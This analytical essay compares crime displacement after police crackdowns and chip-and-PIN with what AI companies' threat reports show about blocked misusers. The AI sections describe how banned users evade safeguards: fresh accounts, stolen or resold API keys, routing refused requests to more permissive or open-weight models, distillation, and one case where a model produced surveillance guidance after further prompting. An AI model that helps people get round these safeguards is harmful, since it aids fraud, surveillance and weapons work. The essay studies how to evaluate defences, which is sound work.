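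In November 2014, an international police operation called Onymous closed several online drug markets at once. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) tracked five large markets for 62 weeks, including three that the operation closed. Of the dealers who had sold only on the closed markets, just 6% were selling on the two surviving markets four weeks after the raids, and just 8% after 12 weeks. Sales on the surviving markets also fell at first, which suggests a diffusion of benefits to markets the operation did not close.

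These figures don't show that more than 90% of the dealers quit, because a dealer could have taken a new name, joined a smaller market or returned to selling in person. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* helps test the first two possibilities. It counted sellers' names across 39 markets and found a drop of 627 names after Onymous (p = 0.014). Renaming can't explain that drop, since a dealer with a new name would still be counted.

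Sales declined for about nine weeks and then rose far above their earlier level. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni conclude that closing markets is ineffective at reducing sales, but the trade had been growing before the raids, so a return to the old level would not be a full recovery. If sales grow by 10% a month and a raid removes 30% of them, they will pass their old level in less than four months but remain 30% below where they would otherwise have been. Sales roughly doubled after Onymous, which makes a large permanent loss unlikely, but the data were too patchy for the researchers to compare this result with the earlier trend.

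One of the surviving markets, Evolution, became much busier after the Onymous police operation, according to *Early warning signals for predicting cryptomarket vendor success* (2023). In March 2015, its administrators disappeared with their users' money. The number of seller names then fell by 910, more than after Onymous. The drop may reflect lost trust, but Evolution was the largest market at the time, so its closure would have removed many sellers whatever the cause.

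Operation Bayonet, in 2017, was designed to damage trust as well as close markets. In early July, the FBI took the leading market, AlphaBay, offline without announcing it, and many users moved to a rival, Hansa, which the Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days and turned off the encryption of private messages so they could read them, then closed the market and announced what they had done.

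van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, examined 220 sellers who joined the next leading market, Dream Market, that July and August. Half came from AlphaBay, 2% from Hansa and 8% from both. The remaining 40% had no traceable history. Sellers without a history kept arriving after the Hansa announcement, while arrivals from Hansa stopped and those from AlphaBay levelled off. Some of the apparent newcomers were probably established sellers who had abandoned their names, along with their ratings and regular customers, to avoid identification. Even among the 131 sellers with a traceable past, about a third had changed their username, their encryption key or both.

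van Wegberg and Verburgh see this as an early sign that Bayonet worked better than ordinary closures. That is plausible, but Hansa had been a small market before AlphaBay closed, so few arrivals from it would have been normal anyway. Some of the unknown sellers may also have been new to the trade. The study covered only about two months and measured sellers' behaviour, not sales.

Sellers can move to a new market more easily when they can take their reputation with them. Until December 2017, a search engine called Grams let buyers look up a seller's username or encryption key and check earlier sales and feedback on other markets. The Hansa operation made it risky for sellers to keep an old username or key, because the police might already have connected it to a real address.

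Police could also try to make sellers less reliable. In an online experiment, *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) tested attacks on sellers' ratings and on their deliveries. Disrupting only some of the deliveries made the market less efficient and reduced sellers' earnings. It is unclear whether this would work for long against real dealers, who have time to adapt.

### Chip-and-PIN cards

Unlike a website closure, which is a single event, a change in how bank cards work is permanent. Between 2003 and 2006, Britain replaced signatures in shops with chip-and-PIN, which requires a secret number and a card with a hard-to-copy chip. This did not protect purchases by phone or online, where a thief needs only the card's details. The British card industry's annual figures show how fraud losses changed.

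| Losses on British cards (£ million) | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In British shops, face to face | 219 | 72 | 99 | 67 |
| Remote purchases (online, phone and mail order) | 151 | 213 | 328 | 227 |
| Fraud abroad | 93 | 117 | 230 | 94 |
| All card fraud | 505 | 427 | 610 | 365 |

The first three rows overlap and leave out some kinds of fraud, so they don't add up to the total. Between 2004 and 2006, losses in shops fell by £147 million and losses on remote purchases rose by £62 million. If displacement caused that whole rise, it offset about 42% of the fall in shop losses.

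Whether total losses from card fraud fell depends on the year. They were 15% lower in 2006 than in 2004, but 21% above the 2004 level in 2008. By then, criminals were copying British cards and using them in countries where machines still read the magnetic strip, and remote fraud had more than doubled. By 2010, after banks and retailers had introduced passwords and better automated checks for online purchases and more countries had adopted chips, losses were 28% below their 2004 level. They later rose again, reaching £618 million in 2016, including £432 million from remote purchases.

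The figures for 2008 show that a barrier can work very well where it applies while total losses rise. They don't prove that displacement outweighed the savings, because online shopping grew rapidly throughout this period and remote fraud would probably have increased even without chip-and-PIN.

### Banned communities

Websites also ban whole communities for hateful or threatening posts. Much of this behaviour isn't criminal, but the bans raise the same question about where people go. In 2021, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two communities that moved to their own websites after the discussion site Reddit restricted or banned them. One was made up of supporters of Donald Trump and the other of "incels", men who define themselves by their lack of sexual relationships and often blame women for it.

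Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move. But users from the Trump community showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation in their language. In the formula for net effect, d was below 1 but s may have been above 1. Suppose 40% of the activity moves. If it becomes twice as harmful, total harm still falls by 20%, but if it becomes three times as harmful, total harm rises by 20%. The study measured language, not violence, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth.

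An online community that shrinks may grow back. Vu and colleagues report that a harassment forum recovered a few months after several technology companies tried to shut it down in late 2022.

### Who stops, and for how long

The people easiest to deter are casual customers, people who haven't started yet and sellers with little commitment to the business. After the first seizures in 2022, 23 of the 48 booters stayed closed, and at least two of their operators tried to sell their websites or source code or looked for freelance work. Nobody quit after the second round, but most of those operators had already reopened after an earlier seizure. A repeat operation can therefore have a smaller effect than the first because the people who were easiest to deter have already left.

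Successful drug dealers have more reason to continue than less successful ones. *Early warning signals for predicting cryptomarket vendor success* reports that dealers who move to a new market and keep their identity mostly have many sales and good reputations. The few dealers whom researchers traced after Operation Onymous may therefore have accounted for a larger share of the trade than their number suggests.

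Online, supply recovers much faster than total offending. Booters reopened within hours or days, but attacks stayed low for three to 13 weeks after the events that reduced them. Darknet sales took about two months to recover after Onymous. That is still quick compared with the street studies, which rarely found that all the prevented crime had reappeared nearby. The comparison isn't entirely fair because many of the street studies measured crime while extra patrols were still under way, whereas a website seizure is over in a day.

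The interventions with longer-lasting effects made it harder for buyers and sellers to find each other. Closing one large booter reduced attacks for three weeks, but closing the forum where many booters advertised reduced them for 13 weeks. Damaged trust could have a similar effect by making a familiar name a liability, though the evidence from Bayonet shows higher costs for sellers, not a lasting fall in sales. Chip-and-PIN had the most durable effect on the crime it targeted. Thieves could not wait for the barrier to go away, and in 2010 fraud in British shops was still 69% lower than in 2004.

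## Where do blocked AI misusers go?

When police closed a booter, researchers could compare weekly attack counts before and after. Nobody publishes a similar count for AI misuse. The best evidence comes from AI companies' threat reports, which describe people the companies have caught misusing their models. The reports contain good examples of misusers who came back, switched models or used somebody else's account, but they are much less helpful for judging how common each response is or whether a safeguard caused it.

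Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 is the most detailed source. It contains about three dozen case studies of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, covering hacking, propaganda, surveillance, weapons development, biology and fraud, along with several cases of companies copying Anthropic's models. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so the report probably includes too many persistent, well-organised misusers and too few people who lost interest after one refusal.

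### Giving up or trying again

None of the cases clearly shows a misuser giving up altogether. In the closest case, a Russian-speaking propagandist who supplied a radio station in the Central African Republic partly retreated. The propagandist wanted material that named real people as militants, so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the propagandist turned to stories based on anonymous sources. The operation continued, but apparently without its most dangerous element. In the formula for net effect, d was 1 because all the misuse returned, but s, its relative harm, had fallen.

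Misusers who fail to get access to a model don't necessarily give up. One Russian-speaking criminal who wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways of reaching the model, and all of them failed. The safeguards protected the model, but the criminal may still be trying.

Other misusers kept using Claude and asked again after it refused. Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to control. In an Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests for help with malware and phishing, but the safeguards were less consistent when a request's purpose was less obvious. Counting these refusals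 as harm prevented would overstate what the safeguards achieved.

### Returning under a new account

The best-documented case of blocked users returning began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, since such research can also help develop vaccines.

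Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the platform's traffic. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform on ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists could still reach Claude through other companies' services, and the virus research continued, with Claude helping to edit the results.

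The ban seems to have delayed the operator very little, since a new account got around it. The classifier had a more lasting effect. It had blocked every exchange connected with the original grant request, and it continued to hinder the operator enough that they built a way to handle biology questions without Claude.

Some misusers prepare for bans. One person in rural Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news used 29 Claude accounts, one after another. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

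OpenAI also reported in October 2025 that a probably Russian influence operation called "Stop News" had come back after an earlier disruption. This time it used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use with other companies' models.

An earlier section defined r as the probability that a provider recognises a banned user who comes back. These cases show that r is below 1, at least at first, but estimating it would require knowing how many banned users returned unnoticed. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to open new accounts and has built detection around the operation's habits. If that detection works, it would raise r. Anthropic can also require users who show signs of abuse to verify their identity, and it bans those who don't.

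### Moving to a less guarded model

A blocked misuser can sometimes switch to a less guarded model from the same company. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered a researcher who had spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models, first Sonnet 4 and then, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says its classifiers confined the work to these models by blocking such research on stronger ones. It judges that the help was mostly clerical and much less valuable than a stronger model's would have been.

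If Anthropic is right, this is displacement with a low s, which is what a company would hope for when it puts its best safeguards on its best models. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic does not describe the researcher trying a stronger model and failing. The record would look much the same if the researcher had chosen a cheap model for routine work or had never changed the settings. The low estimate of harm also comes from Anthropic.

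The clearest evidence of why blocked misusers switch models comes from Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that tried to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models by collecting their answers. Zhipu's employees first targeted Fable, but its safeguards disrupted the attempt and the company eventually gave up on that model. Anthropic then observed Zhipu's employees switching to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

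This is the only case in the collection with all the evidence needed to show displacement: an attempt, an obstacle, a switch and a stated reason. It involves a company with a research budget and many accounts, so it is a poor guide to how an ordinary fraudster would behave. But it shows that safeguards can shift misuse to lower-tier models from the same developer and to a rival's models at the same time.

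The chikungunya platform comes close to this standard of evidence. Its developer knew that the scientists disliked Claude's refusals and arranged for a competitor's model to answer the requests that Claude would reject. After the May bans, the developer directed biology requests to more permissive models before Claude could refuse them. Because the developer had done this for all the platform's users, the scientists didn't each have to find another model, and Claude's refusals affected them only through any difference in the quality of the answers.

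People blocked by one AI model have reason to try another provider's, because some safeguards are much easier to defeat. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, found in July 2026 that the cost of defeating safeguards differed more than a hundredfold between leading models. Car thieves in Mexico switched targets in a similar way, stealing other cars when they could recognise which ones had trackers. AI users can also discover which models refuse them, so a strong safeguard on one model may reduce misuse of that model more than it reduces misuse overall.

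Other apparent moves between companies are harder to interpret. OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z" in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation linked to the same actor. OpenAI calls this a striking example of how misusers hop between models. The actor may have switched to Anthropic's model after OpenAI banned it, but it may also have used both companies' models all along and been caught at different times.

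A Kenyan case has the same weakness. OpenAI told Anthropic about a misuser who had returned to its platform, and the tip led Anthropic to an account that was using Claude to write batches of 50 political tweets designed to look like spontaneous public opinion. The user may have turned to Claude because OpenAI had intervened, or may have wanted a second source of tweets anyway.

Misusers also combine models because each does a different job. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio running more than 20 deceptive dating apps, where at least 25,000 people talked to invented partners during two weeks in April 2026. Claude wrote about 2.4 million of the messages, a smaller model from another company suggested replies for the studio's human workers, and a third model edited pictures. The studio was not using any of them to replace a blocked model. If Anthropic had banned the studio a month earlier,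 the smaller model might have taken over Claude's conversations, but the studio's use of it does not show that it could have handled them as well as Claude did.

### Using stolen or resold access

A misuser can use someone else's account instead of opening a new one. Companies that build AI into their software have a key, a secret code that identifies the customer and charges the usage to its account. Anthropic linked several criminal groups to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. These groups stole AI keys from several organisations they broke into. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks, and in that time broke into a French retail chain and probed another company's systems.

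A stolen key can be a good substitute for an account even if it lasts only three weeks, because these criminals work quickly. One of their breaches went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, and another went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

A French-speaking political hacker lasted even longer, running a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacker targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked. Anthropic says that in all these cases the thieves took the keys from its customers and did not break into its own systems.

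Criminals have reasons to steal keys even if no AI company has ever banned them. They can sell the keys, run attacks at the owner's expense and hide behind the owner's identity. Some of the attackers already had working access of their own and switched to a victim's key when they found one. Their use of stolen keys is evidence that they wanted free and anonymous access, but only weak evidence that safeguards displaced them.

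Resold access is more clearly connected to a safeguard. Anthropic does not serve China, Russia or Iran, so resellers buy accounts, steal them or open them under false names, and sell access to people there. The regional block must create much of this demand. However, it excludes everyone in those countries, whatever their purpose, so many of the resellers' customers are probably ordinary programmers and students. The size of the resale market therefore does not show how much misuse has been displaced.

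Resale also makes monitoring harder. One account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the project focused on weakening a virus. A provider that sees a dozen people's requests under one account can't easily piece together any one person's history, and banning the account for one customer's misuse also cuts off the others.

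Resold access is not always a good substitute for direct access. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole the login details for their accounts. People who want resold access for a crime can hardly complain to the police, just like buyers on darknet drug markets. Fraud among resellers makes it riskier to get round a ban, but it also harms innocent people looking for a bargain.

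Buying or stealing access to Claude helps people evade bans more than it helps them evade classifiers. They avoid the identity check, and a ban falls on somebody else's account, but Claude can still refuse their requests and a classifier can still block them.

### Turning to open-weight models

A misuser who runs an open-weight model has no provider to ban them. The most consequential example in Anthropic's collection is a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, which monitors about 25 million SIM cards. A consultant used Claude to design and build the system, but the finished version runs its models locally. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's design work on Claude, but the system kept working.

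This case shows that a ban can come too late, when the misuser no longer needs the banned service. It doesn't show a blocked user looking for a replacement, because the local models were part of the product. In a similar case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but by the time Anthropic banned the group, it had already built simulation software that worked offline.

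Some misusers choose a monitored service over freely available models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to produce comments and images about data centres, tariffs and American technology. OpenAI does not allow access from China, so the operators had to disguise their location to use ChatGPT, where OpenAI could monitor and ban them. They could have used Chinese open-weight models, as another Chinese operation claimed to be doing.

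OpenAI says it can't determine why these users chose ChatGPT. They may have wanted better English or found it more convenient, but avoiding safeguards was not their main concern. People who make this choice could suffer a real loss when a ban forces them onto a model they had passed over, so d × s need not equal 1 just because a free alternative exists.

Evidence from outside the AI companies suggests that hackers are using open models more widely. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, described recent attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency attributed much of the increase to the availability of automated hacking tools, which attackers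 combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Security professionals originally developed such tools for authorised testing.

This is good evidence that attackers have substitutes and use them successfully. A company that bans a hacker can't assume the ban will keep the hacker from finding another capable model. The finding also comes from an agency that hears from victims of attacks, so it doesn't depend on what a single AI provider can see.

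This evidence does not show that safeguards drove the attackers to those substitutes. The NCSC finding covers the tools attackers were using, not the ones they had tried before. Cheap models would attract people who send many automated requests even if no company screened for misuse. The hacking tools were also widely available, so newcomers may have started with an open model and never tried one with safeguards. In that case, attacks would have increased without safeguards displacing anyone.

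To attribute the rise to displacement, an investigator would need to find attackers who switched models after a guarded one blocked them. A sudden increase in open-model use just after a company tightened its safeguards would also help, especially if it was limited to the tasks the company had started to block. A general rise over one autumn has too many possible explanations. The mention of resellers doesn't settle the matter either, because some resellers supply access to guarded models.

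The agency's other findings give some reason for hope. Martin reports that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attacks were also easy to detect. Even if attackers have moved to open models, potential victims can still protect themselves without relying on any AI company.

### Why did Fable and Mythos hardly appear?

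All but one of the misuse cases that Anthropic described in September 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The exception was evidently Zhipu's failed attempt to copy Fable. This pattern has at least four possible explanations, including that the tighter controls on Fable and Mythos worked.

Misusers may have avoided Fable because they expected it to block or expose them. Such deterrence would reduce harm if they did not then pursue the misuse another way, but there is no direct evidence of it. Zhipu's employees did stop using the model, but they continued the project.

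There is better evidence that blocked users move down to lower model tiers. Zhipu went from Fable to Opus 4.6, and the bird flu researcher used models from the weakest class. But Anthropic passes blocked requests from Fable to Opus 4.8, which can produce the same pattern even if the user didn't choose to switch. Investigators would have listed such a case under Opus if they recorded the model that answered.

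Misusers also had less opportunity to use the stronger models. Mythos was open only to approved organisations, so its absence is almost no evidence of how the public would have behaved. Fable was available to everyone, but probably for at most the last three of the nine months that the threat report covers. In early June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was still studying its most capable model before making it available to the wider public.

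As a rough calculation, suppose that the 36 or so cases outside copying were spread evenly over the nine months, that Fable was available for three of those months, and that its safeguards made no difference. The chance of finding no cases on Fable then depends on how popular it would have been with misusers.

| Share of misuse that Fable would attract while available | Expected cases out of 36 | Chance of no cases |
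|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 30% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 8% |
| 40% | 4.8 | 0.6% |

The absence of reported Fable misuse could easily be luck if Fable would have attracted only a tenth of misuse without its safeguards, but if misusers would have mostly moved to the strongest model available, the safeguards probably kept them off it. Long-running operations weaken the evidence further, because someone with a working set-up on Opus has little reason to rebuild it for a new model. But Anthropic would have had good reason to publicise serious misuse of its best model, which makes the absence a little more informative.

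The fourth possibility is that people misused Fable and Anthropic missed it, as it has missed other misuse. It learned of the propagandist in the Central African Republic from outside investigators, and of the Kenyan campaign through OpenAI. One Chinese state security bureau used Claude over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. But missed detection can explain the difference between models only if Anthropic was worse at noticing misuse on Fable than on Opus. That seems unlikely, since Fable had more screening, but it could still be true for a few highly skilled users who know how to look harmless.

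Limited exposure explains the absence of Mythos and could explain much of the absence of Fable. In at least one case, misusers certainly moved down the tiers. It is impossible to tell from this evidence how many people the safeguards deterred, but the number could be large.

### A year of banned hackers

A larger set of accounts might show trends that case studies can't. Among the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The ratings combined the threat the user posed, how much Claude had contributed, and the actual or potential damage.

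Guru and colleagues interpret this as a growing danger, and they may be right. Users asked for more help with work inside networks they had already entered. Requests related to finding accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%, and those related to automated data theft rose by 6.2%. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase in risk. Because they selected accounts with enough recorded activity, their sample could also favour more ambitious users.

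Safeguards could produce the same trend by deterring casual misusers. Suppose a provider catches 300 low-risk and 150 higher-risk misusers in one half-year, so a third are higher-risk. If safeguards then deter most of the low-risk misusers, and the provider catches 118 low-risk and 150 higher-risk misusers in the next half-year, the higher-risk share rises to 56%. But the higher-risk group poses the same danger as before, and total misuse has fallen by 40%.

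Displacement could affect the figures too. Help with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords, fell by 8.6% between the two halves. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that attackers had moved on to more significant uses of AI. They might equally have moved their phishing to another model, since a model no longer has to be especially good to write a convincing email.

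Anthropic's data may not include the most capable hackers. Mishcon de Reya points out that they could use open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, in which case the data would understate what the best attackers do. This is a reasonable warning, but nobody has shown how many attackers switch for this reason. The espionage group with the maximum risk score used Claude despite the monitoring, so even well-resourced attackers don't always avoid monitored models.

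The 80% of these users who had misused Claude Code would need a good substitute to carry out long tasks, not just answer questions. Publicly available tools like those the British agency described can turn an ordinary model into such an agent, so losing Claude Code need not end an operation. How much the loss slows an operation depends on the quality of the replacement model, which the figures don't measure. Guru and colleagues found no clear difference in risk between people who used Claude Code and those who used other versions of Claude.

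### What providers cannot see

A provider's records contain the least information about the people its safeguards affected most. People deterred from opening an account don't appear at all. If someone asks one dangerous question, is refused and leaves, the provider may have a log entry, but it can't tell from that entry whether they gave up, tried a rival's model or had only been curious.

Suppose a company bans 1,000 people and later catches 100 of them with new accounts. If the other 900 gave up, only a tenth of the misusers continued, and d is about 0.1. If all 900 moved to rivals or open-weight models, everyone continued, and d is about 1. The company's records would be the same in both cases, and better detection of returning users would not help it tell the two cases apart.

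Threat reports also lack a comparison group. Companies ban the serious misusers they identify, so they have no similar group that they identified and left alone. Anthropic found that most of the propaganda in its cases attracted little or no genuine engagement, and in several cases it had intervened before the operation could build an audience. Those operations might have failed anyway, so it is hard to say how much the bans contributed.

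Even before a ban, a provider sees only part of an operation. Anthropic can watch someone write propaganda, but it relies on outside researchers, other companies and public sources to learn what happens once it is online. After a ban, Anthropic can't see the writing either, unless the person returns and it recognises them. Tips between companies provide some of the missing information, as they did in Kenya. They can't help when a misuser moves to an open-weight model on a private computer, because no provider can distinguish that person from someone who has stopped.

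## How long do restrictions delay attackers, and whom else do they delay?

Someone who loses access to an AI model loses only the difference between that model and the next best tool, and only until an equally good one appears. Suppose a criminal group could carry out ten data thefts a month with the best model and eight with a free one, and that a free model as good as the best appears after five months. Keeping the group off the best model prevents two thefts a month for five months, or ten out of a possible 50. If the group could carry out only one theft a month with the free model, the same delay would prevent 45. In the formula for net effect, s (the relative harm of displaced misuse) would start at 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, and reach 1 in both after five months.

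A developer can prolong the benefit by releasing a better model in the meantime and restricting that one too, which keeps the group five months behind. The value of this delay depends partly on what defenders do with the five months, and a restriction may waste that time if it also keeps them from using the best model.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually estimate the delay by finding an earlier closed model that scored about as well as an open-weight model and counting the time between their releases. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January. The average difference in score was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

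Two government bodies have also estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's general ability level with that of a closed model six months older, and its hacking ability level with that of one four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

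More recent estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) used an Epoch AI index of hacking ability to assess Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind.

| Source | Date | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
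| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon Ergo | General | 3 and 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The gap in hacking ability may have started to widen again after narrowing, though the estimates come from different tests. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has observed came in April 2026, when it tested two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Another jump followed later in the year. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated computer network with stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their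 cyber safeguards disabled, the two Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

All of these lags could be too short, because they count only levels of ability that open-weight models have already reached. The time an open-weight model takes to solve Zero Energy, for example, will enter the averages only once one has solved it. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests, which developers can prepare for, with private ones, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because the outside companies that host open-weight models for private testing don't always run them well.

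Being able to download a model doesn't always mean being able to run it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends running that model on at least 64 specialised chips. People can instead rent access from a hosting company, but the company can then monitor them. Those who want to use their own machine have to wait longer, until a smaller model catches up. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year.

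### Why an average gap misleads

A misuser needs specific abilities rather than average ability. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) argues that treating the gap between open and closed models as a single distance hides which abilities the open models have and lack. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model, show how much this can matter.

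| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Science olympiad questions | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Rewriting software in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| Building exploits for browser flaws | 21.4% | 57.2% |

Losing Mythos Preview would make a large difference to a misuser who needs working exploits, but almost none to one who needs answers to textbook science questions. The gap between the models may be larger than the first two rows show, though, because two models that get nearly everything right can't score very differently.

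The exploit test also gives credit for partial progress, which makes the models look closer together than they are for an attacker who needs a finished exploit. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% on the test, above GLM-5.2. But it did not reach the final stage, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine, for any of the 41 flaws. The best US models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 on average.

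GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but came behind both on an exploit test. Defenders and attackers both need to find flaws, but only attackers need to exploit them on somebody else's system, so this difference slightly favours defence.

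A weaker model can be an adequate substitute if it is cheap enough to use repeatedly. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models completed it in six or seven of ten. If each attempt is independent, ten attempts by Kimi K3 have a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by the best models. Lower prices can make repeated attempts affordable. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 45 times for the price of one Claude run.

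Repetition works less well against a real network, where a failed attempt may alert somebody. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Repetition also doesn't help with a task that the weaker model can never do, and Kimi K3 may never be able to produce a finished browser exploit.

### The gap in biology

Estimates for hacking don't carry over to biology, as AISI itself warns. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biological questions, but measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 complied more often than the US models that CAISI tested.

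Open-weight models probably trail frontier models only slightly in biological knowledge. GLM-5.2 nearly matches frontier models on graduate-level science questions, including biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched its PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and now exceed them by up to 60%. If open-weight models trail by a year or less, they have probably passed the expert level too.

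A would-be bioweapon maker needs practical laboratory skill, materials and time as well as knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. The precaution was reasonable, but those results are weaker evidence of danger than tests showing that the models did help novices.

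A controlled trial can measure more directly how much an AI model helps. Researchers randomly assign novices to use either the model or web search, give both groups the same harmless laboratory task, and compare how many complete it. The difference in completion rates is the model's uplift over web search, not over the next best AI model.

Suppose 10% of novices succeed with web search, 15% with the best open-weight model and 18% with a restricted model. A trial comparing the restricted model with web search would find an uplift of eight percentage points. But blocking access to the restricted model would lower success by only three points among people who switched to the open-weight model. To measure the safeguard's effect, the trial would need a third group that used the open-weight model.

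Trials also need to be large if few participants succeed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, researchers need more than 400 people in each group. A smaller trial that finds no significant difference may have missed a real one.

Developers of open-weight models can affect the gap in biology by removing dangerous material from the training data. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which this substantially reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, though one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. It is less clear whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

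### Copying a model through its answers

Developers of open-weight models can catch up faster through distillation, in which they send a stronger model a huge number of questions and train their own model to produce similar answers. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities but none of its external safeguards, which are separate from the model. The developers can also leave refusals out of the training data, so the new model need not learn to refuse requests.

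Collecting enough answers can take thousands of accounts, as it did for Alibaba. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, now makes GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index. Its attempts to copy American models may have helped, but a company with skilled engineers and its own training methods could have made much of that progress without copying.

Distillation can pass on only what the original model outputs. If a copyist's questions about exploits keep getting blocked, the copyist collects few good examples to train on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. This is plausible, but the weakness could also come from less computing power or less training on hacking tasks.

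If the explanation is right, counting only blocked misusers understates the benefit of screening. A classifier that stops a copyist from collecting exploits also delays an open-weight substitute for everyone else. The earlier calculations assumed a fixed five-month wait for a free model, but a safeguard that lengthens the wait to eight months prevents harm by people who never tried to use the guarded model.

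### A model of who waits

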